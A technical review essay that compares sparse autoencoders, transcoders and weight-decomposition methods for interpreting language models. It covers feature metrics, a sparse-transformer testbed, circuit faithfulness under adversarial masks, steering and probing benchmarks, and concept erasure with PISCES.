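Researchers usually interpret an SAE feature from the passages on which it fires. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret it from the model's matrices instead, without running any text. They studied SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For a feature with encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, they give every token in the vocabulary two scores:

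$$\text{in}_i = W_E\,e_i,\qquad \text{out}_i = W_U^\top\,\text{norm}(d_i).$$

$W_E$ holds the tokens' starting vectors, and $W_U$ turns the final activation into scores for the next token. A high "in" score means the token's starting vector would help activate the feature. A high "out" score means the feature makes the token more likely to come next. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the ten highest "out" scores belong to words such as "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

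Liu and Deng chose three metrics from 23 candidates to judge whether a feature's list of top tokens is coherent. Levenshtein similarity measures how alike the top ten tokens are in spelling. Cosine similarity measures how alike their vectors are inside the model. Entropy over the top 100 tokens measures how concentrated the scores are on a few of them. The metrics correlate only moderately, and a feature must pass all three to count as semantic.

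None of the metrics has a natural cutoff, so Liu and Deng set each metric's cutoff at its median in the layer two-thirds of the way through the model, then used the same cutoffs in every other layer. The table gives the average share of features that pass on their "out" scores, with cutoffs at the median and at looser and stricter percentiles.

| Cutoff | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
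| 25th percentile | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| Median | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 75th percentile | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

The pass rate of about a quarter on Gemma depends heavily on the cutoff. With median cutoffs, half the features in the reference layer pass each metric by construction. If the metrics were independent, 12.5% would pass all three, and if they were identical, 50% would. The pass rate therefore doesn't measure the share of SAE features that are real.

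The pattern across layers is more stable. In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, almost no features in the early layers pass on their "out" scores, but more than half pass in the last layer. The pattern is reversed for the "in" scores. The models probably differ because Gemma uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, while Llama uses a separate matrix for each.

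Liu and Deng also asked a language model to judge whether each feature's five top tokens expressed one meaning, and its answers agreed closely with the metrics (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the sample contained only features that passed all three metrics or failed all three, which left out the doubtful cases. The judge saw only the tokens, so its agreement confirms that the metrics pick out coherent word lists but doesn't show what the features do.

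Ablation tests that more directly. For eight layers in each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng took 100 passing features and found the prompt on which each fired most strongly. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the score of its top token. For comparison, they removed a feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length, but had failed all three metrics. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for passing features, depending on the layer, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs.

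This comparison favours the passing features in two ways. The researchers measured the change at the passing feature's own top token, which the other feature has no particular reason to affect. They also matched the lengths of the decoder directions but not the activations. The passing feature was at its peak, while the other feature only had to be active, so removing the other feature may have been a much smaller change. Their other measure, the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, avoids the first problem but not the second. Its medians were 0.02 to 0.38 for passing features and 0.0001 to 0.005 for the rest.

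A feature that fails the token metrics can still have a function inside the network, so failing is weak evidence that the feature is an artifact of the SAE. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder directions by the query and key matrices of the next layer to see which features would direct attention there. Removing a feature that appeared to direct attention to a narrow set of others changed the attention from its token by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a comparison feature did. For features that appeared to attract attention, the ratios were 9 to 37. In Gemma, the features that failed the token metrics generally played a larger part in attention than those that passed.

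A feature can also pass these tests despite some of the errors that worry Apollo Research. If an SAE learned a "red square" feature in a model that handles colour and shape separately, removing it would lower the scores of both "red" and "square", so the ablation would confirm a causal effect. The feature might fail the token metrics because its list mixes two groups of words, but a genuine feature would fail for the same reason if its concept covered words with little in common.

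Weight components could make this test sharper. Nearly every direction has some nonzero product with a raw matrix, whereas each component is a specific piece of the weights that the network needs on some tokens and not on others. A researcher could remove the "red square" feature and see which components lose causal importance. If a "red" component and a "square" component both did, and removing "red circle" affected the same "red" component and a "circle" one, that would be good evidence that the dictionary had merged concepts that are separate in the weights. Liu and Deng used only raw matrices, so their results don't settle such cases.

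### A language model with known MLP directions

All of these tests lack an answer key. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made one by training a language model whose MLPs are sparse from the start. The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned from short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest on each token:

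$$\text{MLP}(x)=V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big).$$

The output is therefore a sum of at most eight columns of $V_{\text{out}}$, one for each active neuron. These columns are the true write directions, and the rows of $V_{\text{in}}$ are the true read directions. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. A language model described 100 of them from the passages where they fire most strongly, then used only the descriptions to predict where they fire. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the neurons of an ordinary model with the same prediction error. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

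Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of the middle MLP and a transcoder from its input to its output. Both had 8,192 features with eight active, exactly like the MLP. For each true write direction $v_i$, they found the most similar learned direction $r_j$ and averaged the similarities over all $N$ neurons:

$$\text{match}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,\cos(v_i,r_j).$$

The transcoder had a lower normalised reconstruction error than the SAE (0.01 versus 0.038) and a higher average match (0.709 versus 0.465). The researchers then varied the sparsity rule and the number of active features, with three runs for each setting.

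| Setting | Error, SAE | Error, transcoder | Match, SAE | Match, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 active | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| 4 active | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| 16 active | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| 8 active on average (BatchTopK) | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| 8 active, nested dictionaries | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The transcoder did better in every setting, but neither method recovered the true directions. A cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the best of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would reach a similarity of about 0.24. The transcoder reproduced the MLP's output with an error of about 1%, so a very accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that a dictionary has found the right parts.

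Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objectives, because an SAE can reach a low error with geometrically convenient directions, whereas a transcoder has to imitate the MLP's behaviour. They point out that the SAE should have had the easier task, because it receives the vector it has to rebuild, and that vector really is a sparse sum. Another explanation is that the SAE has to work out which eight of 8,192 neurons fired from only 256 numbers, in a single linear step, and may have no solution with zero error. The transcoder does have one, because it receives the MLP's own input and could copy $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$.

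One objection is that the transcoder shares the MLP's form. Korznikov and colleagues reply that it also outperforms SAEs with 4 or 16 active features or a different sparsity rule, when it can no longer copy the MLP exactly. This only partly answers the objection, since every version is still a wide, sparse layer with as many features as the MLP has neurons. The testbed also removes most of the mismatch between transcoder and MLP that Bushnaq and colleagues object to, so the results support transcoders over SAEs for finding write directions but don't answer their objection.

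Korznikov and colleagues didn't test a parameter decomposition. Their model would suit one well, because a valid decomposition of each MLP is already known. Let $n_i$ be the vector that has a 1 for neuron $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $k_i$ be the neuron's read direction. Then

$$V_{\text{in}}=\sum_i n_i k_i^\top,\qquad V_{\text{out}}=\sum_i v_i n_i^\top.$$

Each term is a rank-one weight component. On any token, only the components of the active neurons matter, at most eight in each matrix. Weakening a silent neuron's read component can only bring the neuron's value closer to zero, so it stays silent. Weakening its write component has no effect because that component is multiplied by zero. Any combination of the unneeded components can therefore be removed without changing the output, which exactly satisfies VPD's requirement of mechanistic faithfulness.

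A researcher could run VPD on the model and compare its components with the known split into neurons. If VPD found a different split, the researcher could compare VPD's training loss on the two. A higher loss for VPD's split would mean that its optimisation had failed, and a lower loss would mean that a split other than the neurons scores better on its objective. On most models, nobody can tell these two cases apart. With 8,192 components for each matrix, the decomposition of a single MLP would contain about 138 million numbers, which is close to the size of Goodfire's decomposition of its whole small model. The attention matrices would still have no known split to compare against.

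Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each of its neurons draws most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. This dense copy would be a more realistic test for parameter decomposition but a less certain one, because it still has an error of 7.8% and may compute the same function differently.

### Deleting components and measuring the change with an SAE

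Cao and colleagues tested in the other direction, using a dictionary to judge weight components. They trained a new SAE on the output of each decomposed matrix and chose one of its features as the target. Then they looked for the components that contribute most to that feature, using the approximate write effect described earlier, and subtracted the top $k$ from the weights:

$$W'=W-\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{top }k}u_cv_c^\top.$$

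After the edit, they ran the matrix on a million tokens and calculated what share of the total change in the SAE's features fell on the target:

$$\text{localisation}=\frac{\text{change in target features}}{\text{change in all features}}.$$

They repeated this for 50 single targets, deleting between 1 and 50 components each time, and for sets of up to 50 targets at once. Because larger components cause larger changes, they also divided the localisation by the localisation from deleting the same number of random components. A ratio of 1 means the chosen components were no better than random ones. The table gives this ratio, with the localisation in brackets.

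| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One target feature* | | | |
| ASPD | 3.1 (4.0%) | 2.7 (1.3%) | 6.7 (5.3%) |
| PD Transcoder | 3.0 (4.9%) | 4.3 (1.2%) | 2.5 (5.0%) |
| VPD | 0.9 (1.7%) | 0.5 (0.4%) | 0.9 (2.0%) |
| VPD with local loss | 0.3 (0.7%) | 0.7 (0.6%) | 1.1 (2.1%) |
| *Sets of target features* | | | |
| ASPD | 2.8 (2.2%) | 1.8 (0.8%) | 11.1 (4.4%) |
| PD Transcoder | 2.4 (2.7%) | 4.0 (0.8%) | 2.0 (3.9%) |
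| VPD | 0.9 (1.5%) | 0.4 (0.4%) | 0.8 (1.7%) |
| VPD with local loss | 0.1 (0.2%) | 0.5 (0.4%) | 0.9 (1.5%) |

ASPD and PD Transcoder clearly beat random deletion on all three models, while VPD doesn't on any of them. Even in the best edits, only about 5% of the change fell on the target feature and the rest fell on other features, so "localised" here only means better than random.

The ratios also exaggerate the differences between ASPD and PD Transcoder. On Qwen-3-8B, ASPD's ratio is 6.7 and PD Transcoder's is 2.5, although their localisation is almost the same. The gap comes from the random edits, which scored roughly 0.8% for ASPD and 2.0% for PD Transcoder. On Gemma-2-2B, PD Transcoder has the higher ratio, again with nearly identical localisation. Its components on Gemma were also hard to read, so components can be editable without being easy to read.

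Cao and colleagues call the SAE used for evaluation independent because it comes from a separate training run. But it follows nearly the same recipe as ASPD's own dictionary, with the same text, sparsity rule, number of features, average of 32 active features, learning rate and nested reconstruction loss. The SAE differs in that it is trained on the matrix's output instead of the residual stream, and on 500 million tokens instead of 2 billion. If this recipe merges red and square into one feature, it may do so in both dictionaries. An ASPD component for "red square" would then produce an edit that looks neat when measured with the SAE, even if the matrix contained no such part. The SAE's encoder also determines which components to delete, so the SAE affects both the edit and its evaluation.

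The test also measures changes only on tokens where a target feature is active. It misses damage on all other tokens, which is where ASPD is most likely to cause it. In the days-of-the-week example, the test wouldn't measure how deleting the Monday component changes Thursday's vector unless the Monday feature were also active on Thursday tokens.

VPD's low scores may partly reflect how the test selects components. Ranking components by the size of their effect favours those that strongly affect everything. VPD allows for components that the network uses on almost every token, such as the query component that directs attention to recent tokens in Goodfire's small model. Deleting such a component would change many features at once, because the network really does use it broadly. This can't explain the low scores on Gemma-2-2B, where VPD's components were largely duplicates of each other.

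The ablation experiments give some support to VPD's requirement that unneeded components be removable, though the benefit seems to depend on the method being built around it. When Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement from VPD with the local loss, localisation for single targets fell on every model, from 2.1% to 0.1% on Qwen-3-8B. Adding the requirement to PD Transcoder lowered localisation on Qwen-3-8B from 5.0% to 1.8%.

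A better test would have less in common with the methods it evaluates. The researcher could delete a component and compare how much the model's predictions worsen on text that involves the concept and on text that doesn't. This test would need no SAE and would include the tokens that the present one leaves out.

### Six components or 150

Even with a correct set of components, an explanation of a particular prediction can be wrong, because the researcher has to choose which components to include. Bushnaq and colleagues show how misleading this choice can be with the prompt "The princess lost her crown", where their small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost".

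Hundreds of components are active on the prompt. To find the ones that matter for this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the components and learned new causal importances, keeping as few components as possible while "her" stayed likely. Six components remained when they removed all the unneeded ones together, and 150 remained when they also used random and adversarial masks, as in VPD's training. They then tested both sets in three conditions.

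| Components kept | All others removed | Others at random strengths | Others at adversarial strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six components are a real part of the mechanism, and they form two paths that are easy to understand. One carries the information that "princess" is female to "lost" through the attention module in layer 3. The other detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. These paths have the strongest effects on the output in the larger graph. Deleting the last component of the first path from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The six components also give "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

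The kept components aren't the whole mechanism. Their high probability of 0.895 is a warning sign because the model itself reaches only 0.586, so the discarded components must include some that favour other words. Suppose the kept components add 2 to the score of "her", while one discarded component adds 5 to the score of "his" and another subtracts 5 from it. With both discarded components present or both absent, "her" has a probability of 0.88 against "his". If the only discarded component present is the one that favours "his", that probability drops to 0.05. VPD's masks are meant to catch this kind of cancellation.

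A second prompt, "The prince lost his crown", gave similar results, with six components in one graph and 160 in the other. Of the 150 components in the princess graph, 95 also appear at the same position in the larger prince graph. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six components from the smaller prince graph, the model predicted "his". They suggest that "his" is the model's default and that a female noun has to override it.

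The adversarial result also needs some caution, because VPD's full decomposition breaks down too once the search for bad masks runs long enough. A probability below 0.0005 therefore depends partly on how long the search ran. The larger graph also had an advantage, because its selection had already used adversarial masks. Even so, its probability fell from 1.000 to 0.443, below the model's own 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues take this to mean that the graph still misses some of the computation, and they don't claim to understand all 150 components.

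### Applying the same test to dictionary circuits

Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers look for important parts by removing the others without an adversarial search. They say this includes much of the research on finding subnetworks. Researchers often select circuits of dictionary features this way.

The sparse transformer's circuits are a good candidate for the test. On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that keep 95.6% of this probability when all other neurons are set to zero. Over 16 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to keep 95%. These neurons are the model's own parts, but Korznikov and colleagues chose them with the same method that gave Bushnaq and colleagues six components instead of 150.

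Some of the same warning signs appear. With 20 neurons, the circuit for "The cat saw a mouse and started to" gives "chase" 111% of its original probability, and the one for "hug" reaches 108%. The neurons outside these circuits must, on balance, suppress the right answer. For another prompt, three neurons are enough to predict "mirror", but deleting them leaves 90.5% of its probability, so other neurons can do the same job. Korznikov and colleagues report this second problem and measure it for each circuit, but they didn't search for harmful combinations of the remaining neurons.

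Such a search would take little compute there, because with eight active neurons per layer and token, the prompt about Jack involves roughly 400 neuron activations. A researcher could let each activation outside the circuit take any strength between zero and its normal value.

To test a transcoder circuit in an ordinary model, the researcher has to decide what the search may change. If it may weaken only the features that are active on the prompt, the test is much milder than VPD's, because inactive features stay at zero. In VPD, most unneeded components still respond to the activation, and the search can leave them at full strength. A fair test would also let the search weaken the error terms, which are the differences between the MLPs' outputs and the transcoders' outputs. Otherwise, the circuit could rely on computations that no feature accounts for.

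The harsher version would treat the transcoder's features as weight components and let the search switch on the inactive ones as well. Most transcoders would probably fail badly, for the same reason that seven day-of-the-week components can't all stay switched on. This version is appropriate if a researcher claims that the features are pieces of the model's weights. If the claim is only that they describe what happens on one prompt, the mild version is enough, and failing it would cast serious doubt on the circuit.

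### What agreement between the two methods would show

Suppose a researcher trained VPD and an SAE separately on the same model and found that a component's write direction closely matched a feature's encoder direction. Suppose also that deleting the component on all tokens reduced that feature and little else. These results would rule out some errors specific to one method. The feature would be very unlikely to come from a pattern in the activations that the weights do not use. The component would also have a recognisable effect, which would make its label more credible.

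The agreement has to be stronger than chance. In a residual stream of 768 dimensions, the best of 36,864 random directions has a similarity of about 0.15 to any given direction, so a researcher should compare real matches with those of random components. The two methods must also be able to produce different results. ASPD gives a feature and its component the same switch, so they fire together by design, which isn't evidence about the model.

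Agreement between the two methods wouldn't show that the parts have the right size. Both methods are trained to use few active parts, so if red and square nearly always occurred together in the training text, both could treat them as one. Testing on new text where they occur separately would be a better check than training a second decomposition on the old text. Agreement wouldn't show that the set of parts is complete either. The six components for "her" have clear meanings, and a dictionary might well contain matching features, but the components leave out most of what the prediction depends on.

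Disagreement is harder to interpret. Components from two VPD runs only partly match each other, so a weak match between VPD and a dictionary may be weak evidence about the dictionary. The two methods can also differ when both are right, as with the dictionary's seven features and VPD's two components for the days of the week. Before counting such a mismatch as an error, a researcher would have to check whether the matrix does anything different for Monday than for Tuesday.

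## Choosing the method by the task

Most people who study a model's internals have a specific task in mind, such as detecting when a chatbot starts to discuss weapons or removing information about weapons from the model. For such a task, a dictionary or a weight decomposition has to work better than both the other method and the simple tools people already use. Researchers have run several such comparisons for dictionaries since 2025, often with disappointing results, but very few for weight components.

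### Detecting a concept while a model runs

The simple tool for detecting a concept is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A linear probe learns a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ from labelled examples, and classifies the concept as present when $w\cdot x+b>0$. An SAE feature makes nearly the same calculation with its encoder direction and bias. But the SAE learns its directions without labels, so someone then has to find the feature that matches the concept.

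An SAE feature is computed from the activation, so a probe on the same activation has access to at least as much information. SAEs could still help if their features made a concept easier to pick out under difficult conditions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this by adding SAE-based classifiers to ensembles of ordinary ones. This design favors SAEs, because a method that wins only occasionally can still improve an ensemble. SAEs won on some datasets, but no ensemble that included them consistently beat the ensembles without them. SAEs also seemed useful for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple methods gave similar results.

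Researchers still use the benchmark from that work, a set of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, to rank dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a procedure that, for each task, scales every feature by its average nonzero activation and picks the feature whose average differs most between positive and negative training examples. That feature's activation then serves as the prediction, with no further training. The paper reports a new dictionary's gain over six kinds of SAE, which shows which dictionary is better but not whether any is worth using instead of a probe.

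Nobody appears to have tested weight components in these comparisons. VPD's causal importance is also poorly suited to detecting concepts, because it misses those the model does not use. A probe is the better choice for someone who has labelled examples.

### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to push its output in some direction. With an SAE, the researcher sets one feature to a chosen strength $\alpha$ on every token and leaves the other features and the reconstruction error alone. Because the decoder is linear, the new activation is

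$$x' = x + \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i .$$

One alternative is to ask for the concept in the prompt. Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute. It trains a low-rank matrix and adds it to the model's weights.

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering and detection, compares these options. For steering, a language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. Steering a feature so strongly that the text becomes gibberish therefore scores 0. Prompting scored far higher than both SAE steering and LoRA, and SAEs also did worse than simpler baselines.

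Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result was unfair to SAEs. AxBench relied on feature labels written by a language model and used one steering strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features of Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, in forums from cooking to law. A feature predicted a tag if it fired on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored each match with a variant of the F1 score, which balances missed posts against false alarms. F1 scores for rare and common tags aren't directly comparable, so their variant weights false alarms as if every tag appeared on 0.1% of posts. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, each false alarm counts about ten times.

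The experiment tested each of the 50 best matches at 20 strengths, with 20 instructions per strength, for a total of 400 answers per feature. When the strength was chosen separately for each feature by cross-validation, SAE steering came close to the reference score for LoRA but scored below prompting.

That is a real improvement, although selecting features contributed to it. Before ranking the matches, the pipeline discards features that score badly on a proxy for steering ability, so the result shows that some SAE features steer well. A user who wants one particular concept may find that none of these represents it. Jørgensen and Hansen also call the comparison with prompting unfair in a sense, because the model was trained to follow instructions. This matters for judging SAEs as a scientific tool, but it isn't a practical reason to prefer them.

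*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) reports a clearer advantage for sparse autoencoders over another simple method, which steers with the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text. Many of the strongest features for a concept represented things like punctuation, so Xie used only the most relevant one. Constant steering often made the model repeat one word, so Xie reduced its strength from token to token. With these changes, sparse autoencoder steering beat the difference method on mathematical reasoning and matched it on instruction following. However, Xie notes that steering the reasoning feature worked much like appending a guiding token to the prompt, which is easier to do.

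### Finding concepts nobody has listed

Probes, prompts and LoRAs all need someone to name the concept first. So does Jørgensen and Hansen's labelling, which can only find concepts that already have a tag. The case for dictionaries is strongest when no one has named the concepts in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues' negative results don't count against this use, because all their tasks began with a known concept, and they say SAEs may be useful elsewhere.

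The evidence is mostly examples, such as the features that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Vigouroux and Sharkey also cite work in which SAEs trained on a narrow subject area captured rare concepts that general SAEs miss. This is encouraging for researchers studying a particular subject, but it also confirms that a general dictionary leaves things out, and nobody has a good way to measure how much.

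Weight components can reveal steps in a computation that researchers didn't think to look for. Bushnaq and colleagues were surprised by how many of the roughly 10,000 components in their small model close brackets and other delimiters. In the same model, Vigouroux and Sharkey found a component that is active on CSS indentation but not on Python indentation. A dictionary might well have a feature for CSS indentation too, but the component also identifies the matrix that processes it differently from Python indentation.

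### Explaining one output or one narrow skill

Attribution graphs of transcoder features and of VPD components both aim to explain a single prediction. On the prompt "< u , v >", Goodfire's model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction through 158 components. In layer 1, attention copies information about the opening bracket to "v". Partly because of that information, a query in layer 2 attends to opening delimiters, which brings in more detail. Two MLP components in the last two layers raise the probability of the right kind of closing bracket. Deleting one lowers the probability to 0.158, deleting the other lowers it to 0.243, and deleting both lowers it to 0.046. The lost probability moves to other closing delimiters, so the two components seem to supply the type of bracket rather than the fact that something is open.

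This account is more complete than most graphs, but it required a full decomposition of the model and a lot of reading. Two newer methods try to answer narrow questions with less work.

One method is the targeted decomposition that Vigouroux and Sharkey propose. Running VPD on only the prompts of interest doesn't work, as a small example shows. Suppose the matrix is the two-by-two identity and the only prompt produces the activation $(1,0)$. A component with write direction $(1,0)$ and read direction $(1,k)$ gives the right output for every value of $k$. But on the input $(0,1)$ it writes $(k,0)$, so deleting it there would cause unintended damage if $k$ is nonzero.

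Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on two streams of text. On the target text, a few components must reproduce the output while an adversary weakens a catch-all component, which holds the rest of each matrix. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays fully on, but any component that matters still adds to the penalty on causal importance. In the example, a nonzero $k$ would make the component matter on $(0,1)$, so the penalty pushes $k$ towards zero.

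They applied this to all the CSS code in the training data, using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition of Goodfire's model. This produced 1,638 components instead of 9,972. A model made from these components alone stays fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language the divergence is at least 2, and on English the model mostly predicts "the".

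The method also gives consistent results when one target is contained in another. Using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", it found 77 components, 69 of which had a strong match in separate decompositions of the two prompts. But those prompts activate 1,708 components in the full decomposition. This is partly because components that always fire together on the target text can merge into one, so a very narrow target gives coarse parts. The method may also miss backup mechanisms, because when two mechanisms do the same job, the penalty favours keeping one and leaving the other in the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey saw this in a toy model they had trained to do a task twice, and found early signs of it in the CSS decomposition.

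The other method, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, needs even less compute. It splits a weight matrix into two factors that are mostly zeros. Each index the factors share is a unit that reads from a few input coordinates and writes to a few output coordinates. The fitting procedure alternates between the factors, refitting one while holding the other fixed and keeping only the largest entries. It minimises the error on a small sample of real activations, so the few nonzero entries represent directions the model uses.

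To extract a circuit, a researcher ranks the units by a gradient estimate of their effect on a task, keeps the highest-ranked ones and sets the rest to their average activation. The researcher then measures how much of the task score remains, and how much is lost when only the chosen units are set to their averages. On one matrix of GPT-2 small, sparse weight decomposition reached a low prediction error after a few thousand tokens of text, while a transcoder needed about a million. At nearly equal error, its circuits needed fewer nonzero weights than the transcoder's on all four tasks tested. The advantage held on one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B.

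Counting nonzero weights favors the method, though. For the GPT-2 matrix, a single ordinary rank-one component has up to 3,840 nonzero entries because nothing pushes them to zero. A few such components can therefore look like a larger circuit than many sparse units, although the method's circuits reportedly also need fewer units. A short list of residual-stream coordinates also isn't obviously easier to interpret than one direction, since the individual coordinates have no special meaning. The circuits weren't tested with an adversarial search, and Goodfire's pronoun example showed how much plain removal can miss. Published VPD never reached a low enough error for the circuit comparison, so the VPD results there come from a variant trained to reproduce the matrix's own output.

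Replacing every attention and MLP matrix of GPT-2 small at once compounded the errors, giving a prediction loss of 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero entries reduced the loss to 3.44, which matches a sparse model trained from scratch (3.45) while using 20.6 million tokens instead of 2.9 billion. However, the adjustment trains the entries to predict text, not to match the original matrices, so the result may be a good sparse model without being a faithful description of GPT-2.

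### Explaining attention

Weight components have their clearest advantage in attention, which the usual transcoder procedure leaves unexplained. Harish Kamath and colleagues have extended transcoder graphs to attention layers but, according to Bushnaq and colleagues, didn't find a way to split those layers into units that span several heads.

In Goodfire's model, the second head of layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer behave similarly. VPD attributes this behaviour to a single pair, the query and key components that matter on almost every token. Both have substantial weight in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's contribution from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had a fair amount of it. The heads seem to read from somewhat different parts of the residual stream,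 which would let the layer carry more information forward than one head could, but the measured effect is weak.

The same query component also works with a key component for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this pairing matters on 16% of tokens. The first and sixth heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while the fifth attends to ones much further back. One pair of components describes a job that would otherwise be split across separate descriptions of six heads.

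The units from sparse weight decomposition also closely reproduced the attention pattern of one head in GPT-2 small (a KL divergence of 0.04), and deleting a single query unit moved most of the attention to the first token. This example came from a search for strong candidates, so it may not be typical.

The VPD evidence comes mainly from one layer of one small model, and the components may be less stable than they look. When Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated a targeted decomposition from a different random initialization, most directions matched well, but the write directions of the query and key components matched less well. A query and a key can rotate together without changing the attention pattern, so the pair may be more reliable than either one alone.

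### Editing and erasing knowledge

Goodfire tested whether VPD could be used to edit a model by hand. In layer 2, several components of the MLP output matrix respond to the opening character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the write direction of one of these components with the direction that makes the model predict "o", so that every emoticon would become a surprised face. They measured the damage on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and on all other text.

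A LoRA trained on the same matrix with 10 examples did less damage nearby than the manual edit but more elsewhere. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures.

This outcome is not very surprising, because the manual edit adds a rank-one matrix to the weights, which is the kind of change a LoRA can learn. With enough data and the right objective, a LoRA ought to do at least as well. The LoRA also depended on the component for its training data, which consisted of the tokens where the component mattered. Without the decomposition, someone would have had to label emoticon openings another way. Bushnaq and colleagues also say that they chose an easy case and used the first editing technique they tried. The experiment suggests using components to locate a behaviour and then optimisation to edit it, a combination they propose but haven't tested.

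Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a stricter test on a 12-layer model. Their targeted decomposition found 248 components for "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Deleting the ones specific to these lines removed the model's ability to complete them with "np" and "pd", with almost no change on other text. They then swapped the write directions of two pairs of components, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside real code. The training had not optimised for this. They tried only these two pairs, so the result isn't the best of many attempts. But they acknowledge that short memorised phrases are easy targets, and they did not try the same edit with LoRA.

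The sparse-weight researchers compared their edit with a LoRA on one prompt, "The opposite of up is". Their edit disturbed unrelated prompts less than the LoRA did for the same gain. But the strongest version of the edit raised the odds of "down" over "left" by only about 24%, and they checked side effects on just seven prompts. Cao and colleagues' deletions with ASPD were better than random deletions, but most of the change still fell outside the target.

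For erasing a whole concept, the best evidence comes from a hybrid of the two approaches. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use an SAE to decide which weights to change. An MLP's output is a sum of its neurons' write vectors, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. An SAE trained on MLP outputs can therefore also take a neuron's write vector, which is a column of weights, and split it into features. The procedure has four steps:

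1. Find the features that raise or lower the probability of words related to the concept, such as "Hogwarts" for Harry Potter, and check them by hand.
2. Select the neurons whose write vectors contain a lot of any of these features.
3. Set those features to a negative value in each selected vector.
4. Rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

The researchers don't edit every neuron, because each rebuilding step introduces a small error and the errors add up.

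The PISCES paper removes eleven concepts from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and compares its method with four others. ELM and RMU fine-tune the model, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit change its weights directly. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's, which should be low on the removed concept and high on similar topics. The relearning columns show accuracy on the concept after further training on related text that doesn't contain the answers. This accuracy should stay low if the knowledge is really gone.

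| Method | Gemma: concept | Gemma: similar topics | Gemma: after relearning | Llama: concept | Llama: similar topics | Llama: after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

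PISCES's lead in removing the concept is within the margin of error on both models, and on Llama, RMU preserves knowledge of similar topics just as well. PISCES's large advantage is in resistance to relearning. Only MEMIT on Gemma matches it, and MEMIT destroys most of what that model knows about similar topics. Even with PISCES, relearning restored half to two-thirds of the original accuracy, which is a serious weakness if the knowledge is dangerous.

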